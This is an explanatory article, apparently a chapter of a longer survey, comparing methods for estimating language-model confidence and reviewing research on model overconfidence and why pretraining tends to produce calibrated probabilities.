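The most direct method multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which gives the middle column. It needs almost no extra computation, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway, but researchers must be able to see them, and many commercial services don't show them. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 ways of estimating confidence by the access they need, and 16 of them need access to the model's internal calculations.

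Multiplying penalizes long answers. "The capital is Regina" gets half the confidence of "Regina". A common correction is length normalization, which takes the geometric mean of the L token probabilities:

confidence = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_L)^(1/L)

In the example, this creates a new problem, because "The capital is Saskatoon" now scores 0.47 and the one-word answer "Regina" scores only 0.40. Once the invented model has written "The", the words "capital" and "is" are certain to follow, so they raise the average without indicating which city is right.

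*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares the two versions on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using the small open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. Length normalization lowered the ECE from 0.58 to 0.38 and the Brier score from 0.58 to 0.43. Assigning a confidence of 0.5 to every question would give a Brier score of 0.25, which is far better than either version's.

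Neither version adds up the probabilities of the different phrasings of an answer. This is easy when the only possible outputs are A, B, C and D, but free-form answers have too many phrasings to list.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues proposed a way around the phrasing problem. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true. The model's confidence, usually written P(True), is the probability it assigns to the token "True". "Regina" and "The capital is Regina" should get similar values, because the probability is for a judgment of the answer rather than for its wording.

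Kadavath and colleagues found that this confidence tended to be higher for right answers, though not always, according to the summary in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). They worked mainly with models without preference training, so their results may not apply to today's assistants.

Papers differ in how they read the probability of "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* adds up the probabilities of several spellings of the word, including versions with capitals or a leading space. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) labels "True" as option A and uses the probability of that letter. If a service does not provide probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and count how often the model answers "True".

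On ARC-Challenge, P(True) had a Brier score of 0.36 or 0.37, depending on the prompt, which is better than either version of answer probability but worse than always giving a confidence of 0.5. The method's weakness is that the same network produces the answer and judges it. If the network learned the wrong capital for a country in training, it will probably also judge that answer to be true.

### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

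Sampling agreement needs no access to probabilities. Researchers group the samples that mean the same thing and use the largest group's share as the confidence score. With enough samples, the invented model would get 0.70 for Regina, however it phrased the answer. The method requires many full answers to every question and a reliable way to tell whether two answers match. A second language model often does the matching.

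Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses all the groups and not just the largest. If group k has share s_k, then

H = −Σ_k s_k log s_k.

The entropy, H, is 0 when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers spread across different meanings. For the invented model, with groups of 0.70 and 0.30, H is 0.61. Treating all five outputs as different answers would have given 1.42, most of it due to wording. Entropy has to be converted into a confidence because it is not a probability. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts zero entropy to a confidence of 1, with confidence falling toward 0 as entropy grows. One function with that shape, exp(−H), would give 0.54 here, well below the 0.70 from agreement.

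Both methods measure repeatability. A model that answers Saskatoon every time has perfect agreement and zero semantic entropy, just like a model that answers Regina every time, so semantic entropy cannot flag the error. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, call such an error "stably wrong". Semantic entropy can flag what they call "dispersed wrong" errors, in which the samples scatter over several wrong answers. They found both patterns when they sampled Llama-3-8B ten times on each of a set of trivia questions.

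A model can often give the same wrong answer when asked a question repeatedly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, the full-size GPT-4.1 had a mean agreement of 0.89 across samples, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. Agreement was at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower agreement, at 0.82, but its majority answer was right slightly more often, at 52%.

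For 28% of the questions, everyone who ran GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement, even though each person wrote their own prompt, so more sampling would not have fixed these errors. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that some of the agreement came from their position on the list. Higher agreement still went with more right answers for every model, prompt and test in the study, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

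Agreement can also be too low. If the task is to name any city in Saskatchewan, a model that says Regina half the time and Saskatoon the other half has an agreement of 0.5 but is always right.

### Comparing different models

A model's own samples can't expose an error that it repeats every time, but another model's answers might. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a paper led from MIT, built a score on this idea. It starts with two quantities:

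- self-disagreement = 1 − the average similarity between two answers from the same model
- total uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity between the model's answers and those of a comparison group of models

The difference between them is the extra disagreement that appears when other models answer. The researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether this is the right model to rely on.

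Suppose a model always gives the wrong answer, Saskatoon, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same city and 0 otherwise. The model's self-disagreement is 0. If four other models all answer Regina, total uncertainty is 1, and the error is easy to detect. If two of the four also answer Saskatoon, total uncertainty is 0.5. If all four do, it is 0 and the method misses the error.

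The comparison models therefore have to make different mistakes. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that choosing models from different companies was the easiest way to get suitable variety and worked better than more complex approaches.

The researchers tested five open models of similar size on ten tasks, including trivia, mathematics, translation and summarization. They drew ten answers in each case, either all from one model or two from each of five. With all the results pooled, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for self-disagreement. The average gain was larger, at 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

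These results concern discrimination, so the score still needs converting before it can be read as a probability. The main tests used only the first 100 questions of each dataset. Comparison with weaker models can also worsen discrimination. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models, and using total uncertainty lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63.

Agreement between different companies' models is better evidence than one model's agreement with itself, but a more basic limit is that their errors are not independent. In a small exploratory check, Ding found that the two smaller of three Claude models picked the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would explain.

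### Stated confidence

Researchers can read stated confidence from text alone, so the method works with any model. In a typical example, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, researchers show the model the question and its full response, ask for a confidence score from 0 to 100, and divide it by 100. Researchers can instead ask for words such as "likely". Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, turned such words into numbers using a survey of 123 people.

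The invented model might give 95% as its confidence in Regina. That figure need not match the 0.70 from sampling, because the model generates it as more text. *Extending Minimal Pairs* argues that token probabilities have a theoretical advantage because they don't depend on the model's ability to report its own uncertainty. But token probabilities aren't estimates of truth either, so the advantage may not appear in tests.

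Tian and colleagues compared methods on GPT-4, ChatGPT and other assistants of the time, and found that sampling agreement was often no better calibrated than stated confidence. For GPT-4 on science exam questions, their version of expected calibration error (lower is better) was 0.22 for sampling agreement and 0.20 for stated confidence. It fell to 0.06 when the prompt asked for four possible answers with a probability for each. The researchers took this idea from evidence that considering alternatives reduces overconfidence in people. The change mainly improved calibration, and on these questions the confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as before.

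Stated confidence usually lands on a few round numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to get a finer reading from models that state confidence as a digit d from 0 to 9. It averages over all the digits the model could have written:

confidence = Σ_d P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the probabilities are 0.6 for 9, 0.3 for 8 and 0.1 for 5, the weighted average gives a confidence of 0.88, while the most likely digit alone would give 0.95. Calculating the average requires token probabilities, and the method's main convenience is that it otherwise works without them.

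### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict whether a model's answer is correct from the model's hidden states, the vectors of activations it computes at each token and layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) describes probes on the final layer and on earlier ones.

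Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, trained probes on activations from the last token of the question, before the model had written any answer. For training data, they had each model answer every question 100 times and recorded how often it was right, though ten answers per question worked about as well. Running a trained probe takes less compute than generating a single token.

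Probes need open weights and labelled questions, and they can fail badly on unfamiliar subjects. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a probe trained on school mathematics had a Brier score of 0.86 on SimpleQA. The model was right on only about 4% of those questions, so the probe must have predicted success on nearly all of them. A probe trained on SimpleQA itself scored 0.03, but mostly because it had learned the model's low overall accuracy on the test. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the model's accuracy on each question.

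### One response or the whole question?

Yang and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of calibration. Response calibration compares the model's confidence with whether one particular answer is right. Capability calibration compares confidence with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of its answers that would be right if it answered many times.

The invented model's expected accuracy is 0.70, which is also the best possible confidence for capability calibration, whichever answer the model gives. The best possible confidence in a particular response is 1 if the response is "Regina" and 0 if it is "Saskatoon". The two targets are the same only when a model is always right or always wrong on the question.

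No real method achieves the ideal of assigning every response a confidence of 0 or 1. Assigning 0.70 to every response would be calibrated in the ordinary sense, but a constant confidence wouldn't help a user tell Regina from Saskatoon.

Yang and colleagues prove a simple relation between the two targets. If μ is the expected accuracy on a question and s the confidence, then

(s − μ)² = expected response Brier score − μ(1 − μ).

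This is a rearrangement of the formula from the discussion of honest reporting. In the example, a confidence of 0.70 has a capability error of 0 but an expected response Brier score of 0.21, which is entirely due to the randomness of sampling.

The difference matters when a system can try more than once. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − μ)^k, so four attempts by the invented model would succeed 99% of the time. Someone who knew only that one response was wrong might predict that all four would fail. Yang and colleagues measured this effect on competition mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B with 64 attempts, predictions based on knowing whether one response was correct had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a probe trained to predict expected accuracy.

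### Long answers

A single confidence for a long answer is also ambiguous. Suppose a biography makes ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. The expected share of true claims is 0.9, but if the errors are independent, the chance that every claim is true is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Both numbers could be perfectly calibrated, so a single confidence is meaningless unless the reader knows which one it is.

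Token probabilities are a poor guide to a model's confidence in a long answer. If 199 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and one token, giving a birth year, has a probability of 0.10, the geometric mean is still 0.98, which hides the uncertainty about the year. The product is 0.014, but it would be low for almost any text of that length.

Sampling has a similar difficulty, because two accurate biographies of the same person rarely match completely. The summarization results from Hamidieh and colleagues, who gave each summary one score, show how misleading such differences can be. For Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote acceptable summaries far more often than the other models, the cross-model part of the score had an AUROC of 0.31, so it tended to be higher for good summaries than for bad ones.

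The alternative is to split the answer into separate claims and give each its own confidence, for example by asking the model about the claim directly or counting how many other samples support it. Someone reading a generated biography can then check a doubtful birth year without rejecting the rest. But splitting can introduce errors, and claims often depend on each other. If the biography describes the wrong person of that name, most of its claims will be false together. When confidence comes from counting samples, a false claim that appears in every sample will still look reliable.

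### Which method suits which use?

Papers sometimes use the same name for different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Tian and colleagues report that stated confidence was often better calibrated than the model's "conditional probabilities", but they estimated those probabilities from ten samples, so they were comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, "token probability" means the probability of the confidence digits, not of the answer.

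Yang and colleagues made one of the broader comparisons. The table gives their Brier scores for expected accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Lower scores are better. They asked the model to state its confidence before answering, and their version of P(True) was a yes-or-no question about whether the model could answer correctly. "Recalibrated" means they used labelled questions to fit a curve from raw confidence to accuracy.

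| Method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.081 |
| P(True) | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
| Probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.141 |

The best method differs for each model. P(True) scored 0.287 on Qwen3-8B (lower is better), worse than random numbers would have, but recalibration more than halved that score. Probes did well on all three models, partly because, like recalibration, they learned from labelled questions.

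The methods rank differently in other comparisons. For Mistral-7B, Hamidieh and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.72 for total uncertainty, 0.62 for sampling agreement, 0.58 for semantic entropy, 0.57 for answer probability and 0.49 for P(True), which is about chance. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o check claims that take several steps to verify, the ECE was 0.40 for stated confidence, 0.41 for a score based on token probabilities and 0.27 for a score based on whether the model's judgments were consistent with each other. All these tests used small open models or older commercial ones, so the rankings may not hold for the strongest current systems.

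For a single answer from a commercial model, stated confidence is the practical starting point if the user has labelled past answers to correct it with. Mbacke and colleagues train a small classifier on one or more existing scores, together with the model's results on the most similar past questions. They report consistent improvements, though the best type of classifier varied by task. Such a classifier can also turn a raw score, such as semantic entropy, into a probability.

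Answer probability takes little compute to obtain and works best for multiple-choice questions on open models, where differences in phrasing don't matter. Sampling agreement suits short answers when the extra compute is acceptable and most wrong answers vary from sample to sample. Comparison with models from other companies is worth adding when a confident mistake would have serious consequences, as long as the question has one right answer.

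Some decisions, such as which model should handle a question or how many attempts to allow, are made before there is an answer to judge, so they require an estimate of expected accuracy. A probe provides one with the least compute if the weights are open and the questions resemble the probe's training data. For closed models, the alternative is stated confidence, which did about as well as the probe when Yang and colleagues tested dividing a fixed number of attempts among mathematics problems.

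## How overconfident are current models?

Michael and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of stated confidence. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance, and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six, which the researchers called chat models, were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

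Most prompts asked for brief reasoning, an answer and an honest probability of being right. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option, and the researchers used the probability for the option the model chose. The table shows the study's results averaged over the eleven models, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap in points |
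|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (multiple-choice science) | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval (predicting age at death) | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s.

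Weighting the rows above by their number of questions gives an average confidence of 81% and an average accuracy of 72%. Both are lower than the study's overall figures, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same nine points. If each test counts equally, the gap shrinks to seven points. The gap therefore depends on the mix of tests, and true-or-false trivia supplies 40% of the questions.

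The logic puzzles show most clearly that confidence doesn't always follow accuracy. Four models (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the two Gemini models) solved about 96% of them and stated a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 37%, which is 59 points lower, but their mean confidence was 78%, only 16 points lower. The set is small, with 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers dropped every question that any model had failed to answer in a usable form.

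The model o3 was underconfident by 15 points on the logic puzzles and by 22 on reading comprehension. It was most overconfident on HaluEval, by less than two points. For that test, the researchers gave each model answers to judge, about half of them deliberately wrong, and presented them as the model's own. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence in these answers averaged 96%, while o3's averaged 54%.

### LifeEval

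The hard and easy sets also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A typical prompt describes an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model must guess how old he will be when he dies and state how certain it is that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The questions vary in the person's sex, the age already reached and the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

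The score doesn't depend on what happened to any particular person. If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, its accuracy on the question is the probability that such a person dies between k − r and k + r:

p = Σ S_i q_i, for i from k − r to k + r

Here S_i is the chance of surviving to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Both come from US Social Security life tables. For a guess of 80 with a margin of one year, the sum covers ages 79, 80 and 81. If each has a probability of about 3%, the right confidence is about 9%.

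The best possible guesses would score only 56.8% on average. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%, so they differed much more in confidence than in accuracy. With a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models lowered their confidence on harder questions, but not enough.

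To measure this, the researchers fitted a line for each model relating overconfidence to difficulty. A slope near 0 means confidence falls about as fast as accuracy when questions get harder, and a slope near 1 means confidence hardly falls. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and its average stated confidence was 80% at every margin. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05. The average slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models.

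Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. An automated judge found clear use of specific actuarial values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses. But it found such use in only one of 751 responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose slope was still just 0.18.

### Can noise explain the hard-easy effect?

The hard-easy effect can appear without any bias in judgement. In *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994), Erev, Wallsten and Budescu attributed such patterns in people to random error. A hypothetical test shows how even a perfectly calibrated model can produce the effect.

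Half the questions are hard and half are easy. The model gets 40% of the hard ones right and 80% of the easy ones. It can't observe a question's difficulty directly, but it has a cue that identifies the difficulty correctly three times in four. When the cue indicates an easy question, the chance of a right answer is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70. When it indicates a hard one, the chance is 0.50. The model states these probabilities as its confidence, so its answers at 0.70 are right 70% of the time and its answers at 0.50 are right half the time.

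Now sort the same answers by true difficulty. On the hard questions the cue is wrong a quarter of the time, so mean confidence is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.55, which is 15 points above accuracy. On the easy questions it is 0.65, which is 15 points below. In general, a calibrated model's mean confidence on questions with true accuracy t is about

m + β(t − m),

where m is its accuracy over the whole test and β is the share of the variation in difficulty that its confidence captures, here 0.25. Unless β is 1, the model will appear overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

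Selecting questions by their results can also make a model look more overconfident. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly and always states 50% confidence. If researchers keep only the questions it got wrong, its accuracy on them is 0%, but its stated confidence is still 50%. If the model answered those questions again and its new errors were independent of the old ones, its accuracy would be about 50%.

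LifeEval rules out this kind of selection, because the margin sets the difficulty and the life tables remove luck from the score. The prompt also states the margin, so the model doesn't have to guess which questions are hard. But a model with only a vague idea of how widely lifespans vary might sensibly keep its confidence near the middle. And where the true probability is 10%, confidence can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

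Michael and colleagues call noise the most parsimonious explanation of the effect in people and suggest that it applies to models too. But noise around a calibrated judgement would leave average confidence over the whole test equal to accuracy. The reasoning models came close to this on LifeEval, with 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the chat models had 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. Noise could explain the chat models' gap only if their confidence was calibrated to easier questions than those in LifeEval.

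How to correct overconfidence depends on its cause. Subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score corrects a general bias. But a model that barely distinguishes hard questions from easy ones is already underconfident on the easy ones, and the subtraction would make that worse.

### Newer models

Confidence Bench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its 200 private questions are split equally among four categories. Two test spatial reasoning and precise arithmetic. A third asks for exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The last asks about details that only someone who was present could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

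Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On the unanswerable questions, the stronger models generally stated 25%, the chance level for four options, but guessed right more often than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was by far the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.344 and an accuracy of 55%. Nearly all its stated confidences were near 25% or above 80%. It is newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had an ECE of 0.188, so calibration did not improve with every release.

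Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found in their review that developers rarely publish calibration results. The main public source for many models is Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. It reports accuracy and root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins. The figures below are the May 1, 2026 results given in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, except for the Claude Opus 4.6 row, which comes from a version of *Humanity's Last Exam* with results from February 18.

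| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4% | 80 | 84 |
| Moonshot AI Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 83 |
| Meta Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 97 |

On Confidence Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had ECEs below 0.09. On this exam, their calibration errors were 46 and 51 points. The exam uses RMS error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, but that alone would not explain such a large difference, and the exam's questions are also much harder for these models.

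They are also hard by design, because Scale Labs accepted a question for human review only if several frontier models had failed it or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance. This selection makes models look more overconfident than they would on unfiltered expert questions, especially models that make errors similar to those of the models used as the filter. Wrong answer keys have the same effect, because some right answers are scored as confident errors. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers in the key for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's creators partly replicated that finding.

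### Better calibration or an easier test?

A model's calibration error may fall just because the model has become more accurate, even if it is as confident as before. The last column of the table, which adds accuracy and RMS calibration error, helps to show whether confidence has fallen too. This sum is the highest that mean confidence could have been, because RMS calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. If a model is overconfident by a similar amount at every confidence level, its mean confidence is close to that limit.

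Accuracy rose from 4% for Nova Pro to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while calibration error fell from 80 to 51. The sum of the two, a rough estimate of average confidence, rose from 84 to 97. The whole improvement in calibration could therefore have come from higher accuracy, with confidence staying high.

Comparing models of similar accuracy is more informative. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were two points apart in accuracy but 13 apart in calibration error. After Scale's September 2026 update, the second-place model on its leaderboard had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of only 20, so its mean confidence was at most 67%. Among all models with accuracies between 18% and 22%, calibration errors ranged from 34 to 72. These differences do reflect how the models assign confidence. The comparison is often impossible for the newest models. Scale lists an accuracy of 46%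 for Sonnet 5.5, for example, but no calibration error.

The same distinction applies when researchers change the format of a test. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models factual questions with and without four answer options. On SimpleQA, the options lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.45 to 0.037. Chhikara, like Tian and colleagues, attributes the improvement to considering alternatives. But GPT-4o's accuracy also rose from 35% to 73%. Mean confidence can again be no higher than accuracy plus ECE, which was 80% without options and 77% with them. GPT-4o may therefore have been about as confident with the options as without them, even though they made the questions much easier.

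Giving GPT-4o answer options on TriviaQA raised its accuracy from 90% to 96% but also raised its ECE from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence. That can't be the full explanation, because overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, which was 4.5% with options. Underconfidence must account for nearly half of the new ECE.

### Are people better calibrated?

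The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes both people and models as modestly calibrated and overconfident. Results from direct comparisons are more mixed. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks, from trivia to predictions of real events. In one study, 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted American football games during the 2023–24 season, then estimated how many of their predictions would be correct.

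| Predictor | Accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% |

People were slightly underconfident, ChatGPT's estimates were almost exactly right on average, and Bard was overconfident, though with only ten weekly sessions the Bard result was of borderline statistical significance. ChatGPT's estimates barely changed from week to week (their standard deviation was 2.2 points, against 12.5 for its accuracy), so a fixed guess near its long-run average accuracy would have looked much the same.

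People and models differed more clearly after some of the other tasks. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, Bittel reports that both tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only people brought their estimates closer to their actual scores afterwards. When asked to identify 20 drawings in a game, Gemini on average predicted that it would get 10 right, got fewer than one right, and then estimated that it had got 14 right.

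*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* concludes that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people are. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. GPT-4o had an ECE of 4 points on college biology, where it was 96% accurate, and 49 points on expert chemistry, where it was 35% accurate. But the human results came from Moore and Healy's earlier experiments, which used different questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

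The researchers also asked models how many of ten questions they could answer, without having them answer any. Based on the results for individual subjects, average ECE fell by 58% for Claude 3 Sonnet and by 43% for GPT-4o. The paper attributes the 58% drop to GPT-4o, apparently because two sets of averages were swapped. Much of the gain may come from generally lower confidence. On college biology, where Llama-3-70B was right 90% of the time, the method raised its ECE from 1 point to 17.

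Assigning personas to the models changed their confidence but not their accuracy. Confidence was higher for expert personas than for laymen, higher for Asian personas than for other races, and lower for women than for other genders. Among age groups, it was highest for middle-aged personas. Stated confidence evidently reflects stereotypes about who sounds sure, so the wording of a prompt can make equally accurate answers look more or less overconfident.

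Claims that models match people can also depend on what "calibrated" means. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* calls both models and human experts calibrated because their more confident choices were more often right, which shows discrimination rather than calibration. On Confidence Bench, a human tester had the lowest ECE, 0.053, but the tester was one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

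### How far the claim holds

It is well established that the confidence models state on hard factual and reasoning questions is too high. On easy reading comprehension and science questions, most models in the study by Michael and colleagues were underconfident. For questions of intermediate difficulty, the result depends on the model. In the author-identification test described earlier, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash overstated its accuracy by 38 points, while the Claude models understated theirs.

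Professional exams often fall in this middle range. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, 29% of the answers GPT-4o gave with a confidence score of 8 or more were wrong, compared with 14% for DeepSeek V3 and 13% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. If a score of 8 means 80%, only GPT-4o among these three was clearly overconfident. The models also gave scores of 8 or more to 94% of their wrong answers, but this is weak evidence of overconfidence because they gave such scores to about 98% of all their answers.

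The evidence is thinner for other measures of confidence. Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probability for GPT-4o and the two Llama models, and found that answer probability was usually higher and slightly worse calibrated. However, the models had written out their reasoning first, and once option C appears there as the answer, the token "C" becomes very probable whether or not it is right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) reports that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, so they may still be better for filtering out wrong answers. Agreement between sampled answers can also be far too high, as it was for GPT-4.1 on hard science questions. Nearly all of these figures come from post-trained models answering each question once, and base models or models in a debate may behave differently.

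## Why does pretraining tend to produce calibrated probabilities?

Base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, are often well calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. The usual explanation is that pretraining penalizes predictions with the log score described earlier, here called log loss or cross-entropy.

### Where log loss is lowest

Suppose a phrase occurs many times in the training text. The next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" the other 30%, and nothing in the earlier text indicates which it will be. If the network gives "yes" a probability of p, its average loss is

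L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

| Probability given to "yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The slope of L is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7. Increasing p from 0.70 to 0.99 lowers the loss on each "yes" from 0.36 to 0.01 but raises the loss on each "no" from 1.2 to 4.6.

The same calculation works for any frequency, so a network with the lowest possible loss in every context would be calibrated. Real networks are far from the lowest possible loss because they miss many clues in the text, so the explanation also has to cover imperfect models.

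### Why an imperfect model can still be calibrated

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its output, such as replacing every 0.9 with 0.7, lowers its expected loss. If events that the model gives a probability of 0.9 happen 70% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 cuts the average loss on them from 0.765 to 0.611. If they happen 90% of the time, any replacement raises the loss. The model may still lack information that would tell those events apart, but that affects its accuracy and discrimination, not its calibration.

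A real network can't make arbitrarily abrupt adjustments, so the main theorem allows only gentle ones, in which the amounts added at two probability levels differ by no more than the levels themselves do. Let G be the most that a gentle adjustment can reduce the mean squared error, and let S be the smooth calibration error described earlier. Then

S² ≤ G ≤ 2S.

For example, if no gentle adjustment reduces the squared error by more than 0.01, S is at most 0.1. In the earlier record of 20 answers, the best gentle adjustment changes every confidence to 0.70, which lowers the Brier score from 0.2505 to 0.21. G is therefore 0.0405, so S is at most 0.20, and its actual value was 0.121. A similar result holds for log loss when the adjustments apply to logits.

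The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes, and it doesn't show that trained networks meet its condition. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that well-trained deep networks should. A few extra layers could compute any gentle adjustment, so such a network should already have learned any adjustment that would noticeably lower the loss.

This argument fails if the model can't represent the adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues give an example using logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve. Half the cases are negative, with a measurement spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with a measurement spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of a positive case is always 0.5, but the curve with the lowest log loss rises from about 0.19 to 0.81. Predicting 0.5 for every case would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

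The argument also fails if the loss is low only on the training data. Developers trained older image classifiers on small datasets until the classifiers fit the training images almost perfectly, and the loss on new images was much higher. This would explain the overconfidence that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in a deep classifier. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers often kept training classifiers even as the loss on new images rose, because they cared about the error rate. With language models, developers watch the loss on new text closely and stop training before it rises.

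### From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

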